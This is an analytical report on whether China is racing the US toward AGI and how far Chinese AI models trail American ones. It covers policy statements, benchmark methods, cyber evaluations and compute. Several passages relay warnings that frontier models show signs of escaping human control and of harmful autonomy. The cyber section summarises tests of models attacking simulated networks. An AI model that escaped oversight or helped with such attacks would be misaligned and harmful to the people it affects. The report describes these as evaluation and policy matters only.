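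Chinese scientists who use "AGI" to mean something like a human mind disagree about how to build it. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that making language models ever larger will be enough. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, think true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. If they are right, putting robots into factories is partly AGI research, and the contrast between America pursuing AGI and China pursuing AI adoption becomes less clear.

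### Beijing on American race talk

President Xi Jinping told an international audience in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", and he asked for a "symphony" instead (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He described AI as an engine of growth and insisted that it remain under human control. He also opposed "overstretching" the idea of national security in AI, and although he named no country, the complaint fits the American export controls. He valued China's core "smart economy" industries at one trillion yuan or more. If he was counting the same industries as the State Council did in 2017, China has reached its 2030 size target four years early.

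Qing Yuan (2026) is more pointed in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"), an essay published that November in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. The essay accuses certain countries of turning AI into a security matter and a political tool, repeatedly imposing export controls, and bypassing the United Nations to form small clubs. It also blames them for a loss of trust between the great powers that holds up work on military AI and joint assessment of risks.

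In the same essay, Qing Yuan warns, as some American safety researchers do, that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan adds that in an "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely fast AI improvement, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival.

The warning takes up one sentence, after longer passages on faked recordings, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shorter version published eleven days later, repeats the warning word for word but drops the attack on export controls. Chinese readers had met the idea before in Caixin Global's *Humanity’s Fate Can’t Be Entrusted to Algorithms* (2025), an opinion piece that relayed a warning by more than 200 prominent figures that some advanced systems already showed harmful autonomous behaviour. The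 Qiushi essay carries more weight because the Party publishes the journal, though it does not commit the government to anything. Qing Yuan would start practical cooperation in weather warnings, public health and disaster relief, where agreement is easier.

Qing Yuan concludes that no country can manage the danger of an intelligence explosion alone, although someone who believes in one could instead conclude that China must reach it first. The essay is therefore some evidence that Chinese officials are interested in the ideas behind the American AGI debate, but it is not evidence that China is racing to build AGI.

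Chinese scholars object more to how Americans describe the contest than to the idea of a contest. Su and Jia, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, think a Cold War frame oversimplifies the world and ignores all but two countries, but they still want policy to rest on an accurate view of US-China competition. A commentary from CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University, says American talk of "existential risks" makes American technology giants look like both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. Another essay on the centre's site argues that great powers must always stay in the first rank of technology, and calls safety and governance the key to winning.

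### What the heads of Chinese companies want

Several Chinese executives speak of AGI much as their American counterparts do. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has said publicly that he hopes to create it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report in which Alibaba's chief executive calls AGI the company's primary objective. The head of Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, has voiced a similar ambition.

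Transformer discounts these statements because the companies spend so much less than American ones. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The comparison is fair for Zhipu but less informative about Alibaba, which can fund research from its large businesses.

The state influences these companies mainly through money. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management, writing in the DigiChina collection, describes a finance ministry proposal to give domestic products a 20 percent price advantage in government purchasing. Subsidies have reportedly halved power costs for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. Zhipu adapted its models to these chips before the five-year plan was final, because large public contracts effectively required it. Sun stresses that the state does not tell firms which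 models to build. Liang can therefore aim at AGI while his company releases cheap, efficient models that fit the government's plans. Costigan thinks company heads know they may talk about AGI, but also know officials have made clear that pursuing it should not become China's only approach to AI.

### The argument that only one side was racing

In a 2025 article in The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the race a "dangerous fiction", and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued that a race to AGI needs at least two participants. American companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AGI, but Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found that most influential Chinese policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and thought current methods promising but probably inadequate. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and it was unclear whether they wanted it. There was no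 sign of a large state investment like the Manhattan Project.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also cite the reform resolution that Xi and other leaders drafted in 2024, which focuses on economic and social development and freeing China from technological bottlenecks. They conclude that the race to AGI was real but was between American companies, "with the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification".

The argument can hold even if AGI is possible and important. Amadori and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh as saying it is plausible that AI could one day let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

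For the period up to 2025, the documents support him on AGI. More than a year later, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) still judged in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

### Replies

The State Council's 2017 plan made world leadership in AI a goal, and the language has since become harsher. Chorzempa found that planners in 2026 wrote of "fierce international competition" and used military metaphors such as storming "heavily fortified positions". He sees striking similarities to Trump's AI Action Plan, including the constant calls to accelerate. Edelman told Brookings that China is competing through cheap, widely usable AI, much as it did with 5G mobile networks. The United States rolled out 5G on a large scale, but officials despaired at having to rely on foreign hardware.

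This is good evidence that China is competing, but it does not rebut Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, who expect rivalry in AI to continue and deny only that China was racing to AGI. A government can compete hard for chips, factories and export markets without believing that a single invention will decide the outcome.

The economic reading of the documents also leaves out the armed forces. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the 2026 plan prioritises what the Chinese military calls "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and on unmanned and autonomous systems.

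A more direct challenge is that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke place the American race in private firms, so they cannot dismiss a Chinese race merely because the state is not directing one. By that standard, Liang and the head of Alibaba have at least declared themselves in the race. Their firms may lack the chips and money to keep up, which would be a reason to doubt a Chinese race to AGI, but it would not show that the firms have a different goal.

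Policy may also have changed in 2026. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, describes the new plan as sharper and more driven by security than the last one, which officials drafted before the American chip controls and ChatGPT. Aschenbrenner warned of what would happen "if and when" the Party mobilized, so the lack of a Chinese AGI programme in 2024 or any other year does not refute him. That condition also makes his warning hard to test, because any amount of Chinese inaction is compatible with it.

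The government's use of computing power would be stronger evidence. Transformer argues that a serious state-led attempt at AGI would require the government to concentrate computing power, and finds no concerted move to do so. The 2026 plan includes a national computing network, but Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes it as a way to send work to underused data centres, which local governments had built with little regard for demand. The ultra-large clusters would come closer to the concentration Transformer describes, but in March 2026 planners were asking only whether they were feasible.

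### Public plans and hidden intentions

Ministries, provinces, banks and companies use China's published plans to decide what to fund, so leaders who wrote one thing while wanting another would misdirect their own system. Triolo reports that major banks began expanding their lending to technology firms in March 2026, some aiming for growth of around 30 percent. The plans are therefore good evidence about programmes that need many people to take part. But leaders could keep an AGI programme out of the plans, which are much weaker evidence about a military laboratory or a quiet decision to reserve the best chips for one company. Outsiders would have to look for signs of these in purchases of chips and electricity.

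Xi was addressing foreign guests when he spoke of a symphony, while the planners were writing for officials at home when they described fierce competition. Both statements may be sincere, but someone who read only one would get the wrong impression of Chinese policy. Even the domestic plan is only a loose guide to what will happen. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls it "long on aspirations and short on specifics".

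Plans also go out of date. The planners wrote their half-sentence on AGI before Moonshot released Kimi K3 and before Qiushi warned of an intelligence explosion, and the leadership can change course before 2031. The near-silence on AGI is good evidence that, up to the spring of 2026, Beijing had not made AGI a task for the whole system. It doesn't show what Xi privately thinks of AGI, or what he would order if an American company announced that it had built it.

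## Tests of how far Chinese models trail

Outsiders can test Chinese models because most leading developers publish them or sell access to them. Stanford HAI's claim that the gap has effectively closed rests on a difference of 2.7 percent, while CAISI estimates that Chinese models trail by eight months. The two figures come from nearly the same formula, so the disagreement is mostly due to what people asked the models to do and how the testers reported the results.

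### What 2.7 percent means

In Arena, the source of Stanford HAI's figure, voters compare answers from two unnamed models. Arena converts the votes into scores, on which a given difference always predicts the same share of wins. If one model has d points more than another, the chance that a voter prefers it is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

The best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model 1,464. Under the rating formula, a 39-point lead means the American model would win about 56 of every 100 comparisons.

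The 39-point gap is 2.7 percent of the lower score, but that percentage depends on where Arena's scale starts, which is arbitrary. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so Arena could add 1,000 points to every model's score without changing any prediction. The gap would then be 1.6 percent, or 8.4 percent if Arena subtracted 1,000 points instead. Temperature ratios also depend on the scale, since 20°C is twice 10°C but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

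The press has reported other percentages. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), an article on the website ChinaTechNews, cites Bloomberg Intelligence as saying that the gap averaged 10 to 15 percent over a year, then fell to 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June. China Daily's figure of 3 percent followed in October. If such a figure comes from the share of tasks that models solve, it at least has a real zero. But it shrinks automatically as both countries' models approach full marks, and it doesn't show whether the remaining tasks are trivial or the only ones that matter.

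The 56 percent is a sound measure of what voters prefer. On everyday questions, two strong models may both give a good answer, and voters then choose on tone or layout, which moves the split closer to even. Few voters can check a long proof or tell whether a program has a hidden flaw. Votes can also favour Chinese models. The blogger scaling01 (2026) noted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat every American model in an Arena contest for building attractive web pages. A company that wants web pages can learn more from that contest than from a test of advanced mathematics.

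### How CAISI's scale works

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on tasks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results by adapting item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The method estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. A question that even strong students fail is probably hard, and a student who solves it is probably strong. CAISI treated the models as students and the tasks as questions.

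It gave each model i a capability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumed that the model solves the task with probability

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Its chance rises towards certainty as its capability increases and falls towards zero as it decreases. A computer then finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the actual successes and failures. CAISI converted the capabilities into points, with every 200 points tripling the odds of solving a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50 percent chance means odds of 1 and an 80 percent chance means odds of 4.

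Under this formula, the odds equal e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in capability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260, and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference is 2.3 steps of 200 points, and each step triples the odds, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 12.5 times (3^2.3) V4 Pro's.

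If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds are then 12.5 to 1, or a 93 percent chance. On a harder task that V4 Pro solves 10 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 58 percent of the time. If V4 Pro solves an easy task 90 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 solves it about 99 percent of the time. The same difference in capability therefore appears as a gap of 43, 48 or 9 percentage points, depending on the task.

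Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so the multiple is very roughly 10 to 16. The unit is also rounded. In a later evaluation with British testers, CAISI equated 400 points with ten times the odds, which is slightly more than tripling twice. By that conversion, GPT-5.5's advantage is about 14 times, and its chance on the even task is still 93 percent. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* confuses odds with probability. It describes a 400-point rise as a tenfold jump in the *probability* of solving a task, which is impossible for a task that a model already solves half the time. Ten times the odds would raise the model's chance from 50 to 91 percent.

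The 12.5-fold difference in odds applies to a single task, and average scores on a whole benchmark usually look much closer. Suppose both models solve the easiest third of a benchmark's tasks and neither solves the hardest third. If V4 Pro solves half of the middle third, it scores 50 percent overall. GPT-5.5, with a 93 percent chance on each of those middle tasks, scores 64 percent.

CAISI estimated the lag in months by comparing V4 Pro's scores with those of American models over time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released some eight months earlier. Trend lines through the scores of the best American and Chinese models gave roughly the same lag.

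The formula's main weakness is that it measures all capability on a single scale. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking gets a score somewhere in between, which may describe neither skill well.

### Two months or eight

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI's table shows how this result could arise without fabricated numbers.

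| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Contest mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Contest mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Contest mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer advanced science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and PhD-level science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
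| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewrite programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Work out the rule behind a visual puzzle | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve difficult hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |

On the first six benchmarks in the table, V4 Pro averages 87.8 percent and Opus 4.6 averages 87.2. On the last three, which DeepSeek's report did not include, V4 Pro averages 40.7 percent and Opus 4.6 averages 56.3. Someone who saw only the first six would conclude that DeepSeek was two or three months behind. CAISI's longer estimate of the lag comes largely from the last three.

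CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, so there is no sign that DeepSeek exaggerated it. The apparent gap depends on which tests are included, and Moonshot's choice of tests for Kimi K3 had a similar effect. Among the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, scaling01 counted 24 on images or agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps) and none on hacking, biology or chemistry. K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. In early results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 still trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

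PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set are held-out tests, meaning their questions are not public. Questions from a public test spread across the internet, where developers collect training data, and a model trained on them, or on many similar questions, can get a score that overstates its ability. CAISI never published PortBench. The ARC Prize Foundation calls its puzzles "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen them.

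But the secrecy of some tests cannot explain the whole difference. CAISI built its hacking benchmark from challenges on an existing training platform and did not count it among the held-out tests, yet V4 Pro did badly on it too. CAISI had found the same pattern in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025. That model scored 89.3 percent on a broad knowledge test, against 89.8 for GPT-5, and slightly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics contest, but on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, it scored 40.0 percent against GPT-5's 73.5.

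Chinese developers may have trained harder for well-known tests, or their models may be weaker at hacking and unfamiliar puzzles. CAISI's results don't show which explanation is right, because its held-out tests also demand different skills from the public ones. A fairer check would use new questions of a familiar kind, such as a fresh mathematics contest, to see whether Chinese scores drop more than American ones.

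The measured gap also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. CAISI gave each of its five fields equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its field. Applied to the nine benchmarks above, that rule gives half of the total weight to the three on which V4 Pro did worst, compared with a third if every benchmark counted equally. Neither is the correct weighting, since a bank, a hospital and a cyber command would each want a different one.

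### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. The leading model was American throughout that period. These figures come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks using item response theory.

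Epoch uses the overall score on each benchmark, whereas CAISI uses results on individual tasks. Epoch gives every benchmark a difficulty, the capability a model needs to score 50 percent, and a slope, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. It then finds the capability score that best fits all of a model's results. A model doesn't have to be tested on every benchmark. Epoch fixes the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

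The seven-month average is based on models released through the end of 2025. Epoch AI has since published scores as of 1 September 2026, which readers can use to calculate more recent lags.

| American model | Score | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.1 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 8.0 |
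| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | December 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | February 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | March 2026 | None by 1 September 2026 | At least 5.9 |

The newest lags are biased downwards, so the last column may overstate how much China is catching up. A lag is listed only once a Chinese model has matched the American one, so for recent American models only the quick matches have had time to appear. GPT-5.4 Pro was still unmatched after almost six months, and its final lag could be much longer.

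Epoch's scores strongly support CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek. Epoch gives V4 Pro 149.2 points, just below GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier. The two organizations used different but overlapping sets of tests, and both placed V4 Pro close to GPT-5. Epoch also puts two other Chinese models from that April, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, one or two points above V4 Pro. These differences are within the margin of error, but they suggest that China's lag may have been slightly shorter than DeepSeek's.

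### Turning scores into months

Scores rise in jumps as developers release new models, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, scored 139.7 points, between OpenAI's o1-mini (136.6) and o1 (142.7). Its lag was 4.3 months if counted from o1-mini, the last American record it had passed, or 1.1 months if counted from o1, the first American model that was better. Epoch's minimum of four months fits the first method.

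Small changes in scores can also change the measured lag by months. On the September 2026 scores, DeepSeek-V2, released 14 months after GPT-4, falls 1.6 points short of it. The first Chinese model to pass GPT-4 is then an Alibaba model released four months later, and the longest lag becomes 18 months. The margin of error on DeepSeek-V2's score is larger than 1.6 points, so it is uncertain which of the two Chinese models caught up with GPT-4 first.

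Drawing a smooth line through the American records avoids the jumps. Epoch's line rises by 14 points a year and passes Kimi K3's score of 157.3 in about the second week of February 2026, five months before K3's release. But Epoch's 90 percent interval for that score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The line crosses those two values in early December and mid-April, so that uncertainty alone allows a lag of three to seven months.

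The date of measurement matters almost as much. Just before K3 came out, the best Chinese score was 153.6, for Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and the lag behind the line was more than eight months. The next day the lag was five months. Between Chinese releases, it grows by one month every month. If no Chinese developer had improved on K3 by late November 2026 and the American line had continued as before, the lag would have been about nine and a half months. That is close to the nine months Ahmed mentioned at the time, so the change since July could have happened without a slowdown in Chinese research.

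Measuring the gap in points and in months can give different impressions of its size. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones. At 14 points a year, the frontier would take almost seven months to gain 8 points. Both averages can be right, because a big American release immediately adds several points to the gap, while the gap in months grows only as time passes.

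The choice of index changed K3's estimated lag more than any of this. On the Artificial Analysis ranking, K3 came just above Anthropic's Opus 4.8, then 49 days old, and below Claude Fable 5, then 37 days old. From this, scaling01 put the lag at 1.2 to 1.6 months, close to Fedasiuk's "matter of weeks". On Epoch's index, scaling01 got 4.4 to 5.3 months. That estimate was preliminary, but Epoch's later score for K3 falls between the same two American models used to set the range, so the range still holds.

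The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 percent of its weight to agents and short programming problems, areas where Chinese developers do well. scaling01 therefore treats it as a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers Epoch's index for general capability. If the trends on each index continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index but never on Epoch's. Neither forecast deserves much confidence, since each extends a line through a handful of releases.

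All of these lags measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. A government may care more about how long Chinese developers will need to match today's best American model. scaling01 estimated that they would take about 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April 2026, although K3 trailed the frontier by only about five months. The time needed to catch up is longer if the frontier has just jumped, as it had then.

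Neither number predicts what would happen if American companies deliberately slowed down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that anyone considering a slowdown should ask how large the gap would be afterwards. The answer depends partly on how much Chinese progress relies on American models and chips. Chinese developers would slow down too if they were mostly following American ones, but would catch up if they were progressing independently.

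### Tests of hacking ability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published results for one field, cyber capabilities, that are a little more favourable to China. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. AISI had earlier measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Both open-weight models in the 2026 comparison, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were Chinese, and the closed models were American.

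AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code, with five attempts at each. The easiest suited someone with technical training but little knowledge of security, and the hardest suited a specialist with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all levels of difficulty as American models released four months before it. V4 Pro matched a model five months older.

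In the second test, models attacked a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than a model released seven months earlier, which was not the leading American model at the time. AISI considers these results weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and because a model that gets stuck may either lack hacking knowledge or be unable to stick to a long plan.

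In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps. AISI warns that its figures do not predict how soon open-weight models will make similar jumps.

Kimi K3 had not done so. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared the model with the best American models on the same simulated network and on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser.

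| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Browser flaws used to run the attacker's own code, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |

The second row shows the most serious result, because an attacker who can run any code on a machine can take it over. K3 made progress on many of the flaws and scored 32 percent overall on the browser test, against 24 for GLM-5.2, but it never completed the final stage. It finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while two of the American models finished it in six and seven. The simulated network had no defenders and a deliberately planted way in, so a complete success shows only that a model could attack a small, badly protected company after someone had given it initial access.

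The Decoder thought the results fitted AISI's earlier estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap. They may, but comparing K3 with the newest American models measures the difference in performance and can't show how many months behind it was. UK AISI and CAISI also based K3's overall cyber score on the browser test alone, so that score is less certain than those of other models.

AISI calculated that, at the developers' prices, one long attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4 Pro roughly 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus. The extra attempts would help if V4 Pro failed at random, but not if it always got stuck at the same step.

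### Models that outsiders cannot test

CAISI and Epoch mainly compare publicly available models, but companies may have better ones internally. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it and released it to a limited group. Counting from February would add six weeks to the lag of any Chinese model that eventually matched it.

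scaling01 suspected in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models because they did not know what the law would allow, and that K3 looked closer to the frontier than it was. If so, the published lags are too short. Chinese companies may keep models back as well, but scaling01 thinks American ones spend longer on safety testing, perhaps an extra month. This is informed guesswork. A measured lag between public models is still useful to a company choosing a product. It is less useful to someone worried about a decisive strategic advantage, who would need to know what each country has in private.

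For people who want to misuse a model, the gap could be smaller in practice than it was in the tests. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the protections on the closed American models to measure the most they could do. The public versions have those protections and may refuse to help a criminal, whereas K3's protections did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests.

### The American government as examiner

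CAISI's findings have been useful to a government that wants American AI to win. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) that the results showed that "American AI dominates". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* warned that CAISI probably had a political agenda.

CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, but that does not make the set neutral, because by the time it tested V4 Pro it already knew from the September 2025 evaluation that DeepSeek was weakest at hacking and software engineering. A government agency concerned with security has good reason to test hacking anyway, but CAISI's choice of benchmarks lengthened the measured lag, whether or not anyone intended it.

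In 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American one, but in 2026 it reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than its American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks, by up to 53 percent, and up to 41 percent more expensive on the others. Its decision to publish the lower costs suggests that it wasn't only trying to make American products look good. A stronger reason to trust the eight-month estimate is that Epoch's scores for V4 Pro and GPT-5 lead to the same result.

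There is less support for CAISI's claim that the gap keeps widening. The Decoder pointed out that the gap had stayed about the same on Artificial Analysis's ranking, while AISI's estimates for hacking show it narrowing. On Epoch's index, the trend depends on the starting date. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project, gives the gap on Epoch's chart as roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. By September 2026 it was about 5. The gap has therefore shrunk by about four-fifths since September 2023, but it has grown since R1's release in January 2025.

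### Where the measures agree

The best American model was ahead on every overall measure taken in 2026, including the one cited by China's state newspaper. Chinese models lead on some tasks, such as building web pages, and *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that GLM-5.2 topped a worldwide ranking for programming agents.

The lag was under a year on every measure that expressed it in months. Estimates for the leading Chinese models of 2026 ranged from a little over one month to about nine, and most were between four and eight. None of these estimates is consistent with a lead of three years or more, which some experts saw in late 2022.

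How far Chinese models trail depends on the work, and different testers find much the same pattern. The models come closest to American ones in users' votes, science exam questions and contest mathematics, and fall furthest behind in hacking and in the unpublished tests. An official choosing a chatbot for a government office could reasonably treat the two countries as level. The browser test is more relevant to an official responsible for defending a power grid. The best American models took control in about half of the cases in that test, and the best Chinese model in none.

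## Counts of chips, money, people and use

Chinese models are a few months behind American ones on the tests, but the two countries differ far more in resources. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

### Chips

Researchers usually count compute in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak speed at 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit. The unit ignores memory, software and the links between chips, which can matter more than raw speed.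 Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold.

A country's share of compute can mean the chips on its soil, the chips its companies own or the chips its developers use. Epoch's figures of 72 and 10 percent come from customs and production records, so they show where chips end up. Its count by owner assigns rented chips to the cloud company and leaves out smuggled ones. If a Chinese developer rents chips in Malaysia, neither count assigns them to China. A Federal Reserve note (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

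Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates its output and Nvidia's as follows.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Total H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million |

Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but their combined computing power is less than 4 percent that of Nvidia's chips. Jake Sullivan said that China makes about 4 percent as many chips as Nvidia, which is right only if he meant computing power.

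Memory is Huawei's main constraint. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor, and Chinese factories make little of it. Epoch thinks about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips in one system, 384 compared with Nvidia's 72. Its newest chip may also cost half as much as Nvidia's and offer the same memory speed per dollar, which helps with running models but not much with training them.

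The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. Epoch's figures also show a severe shortage, but a smaller one. On those figures, a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, almost four times what Nvidia is expected to ship this year.

Chinese developers are nevertheless using more Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of computing power, at least on paper, after official Nvidia exports paused. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open-weight models, reports in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that Chinese chips already run some popular models and are beginning to train others.

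### Electricity

China is short of chips but less short of electricity, of which it generates more than twice as much as the United States. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) lists energy infrastructure among the fields in which China leads. The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The count gives a small server hall the same weight as a giant AI site.

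Cheap power can partly make up for poor chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts for its computers, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. An H100 is rated at 0.7 kilowatts, or about 1.4 after doubling to cover servers and cooling, as Epoch suggests for data centres in general. Huawei therefore uses at least 50 percent more power for the same nominal compute. China has the spare electricity for this, but electricity doesn't produce more chips. Horinger has only 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

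### Money

According to Quartz, private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The Chinese figure leaves out the state's own investment funds, so the real ratio for this kind of funding is at most 23 to 1, and nobody knows how much lower it is.

Including state money does not make the two countries' spending easier to compare. Stanford HAI counts $20.4 billion in American public contracts and grants for AI between 2013 and 2024, less than a tenth of one year's private investment. China announced a $138 billion state-backed fund in 2025, but that is a plan, while the American figure counts commitments already made. Large private announcements are just as uncertain. According to Stanford HAI, the backers of Stargate, an American data-centre venture, said they would invest "between $100 billion and $500 billion" by 2029.

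The investment figures also omit much of large companies' internal spending. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI, mostly chips and buildings, at close to $1 trillion a year worldwide. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so most of this spending probably widens the American advantage.

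The American lead in models is proportionally smaller than the lead in spending. Quartz reports that American developers released 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese developers released 30. Companies can spend billions on serving customers without releasing another notable model.

### Researchers, papers and patents

China produces 23.2 percent of the world's AI publications and 69.7 percent of AI patent filings, according to The Next Web. Patent counts depend heavily on what governments and employers reward, and a filing may cover something no one ever uses. Stanford HAI found that the United States has more high-impact patents, which suggests that China's share of important inventions is lower than 69.7 percent.

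The Next Web reports that AI talent migration to the United States has fallen by 89 percent. The figure covers new arrivals, and the researchers who came in earlier years are mostly still working, so the fall would take years to show up in American models. It could hurt the United States even if China gained nobody, for instance if people stayed in India or Europe.

### Use by firms and the public

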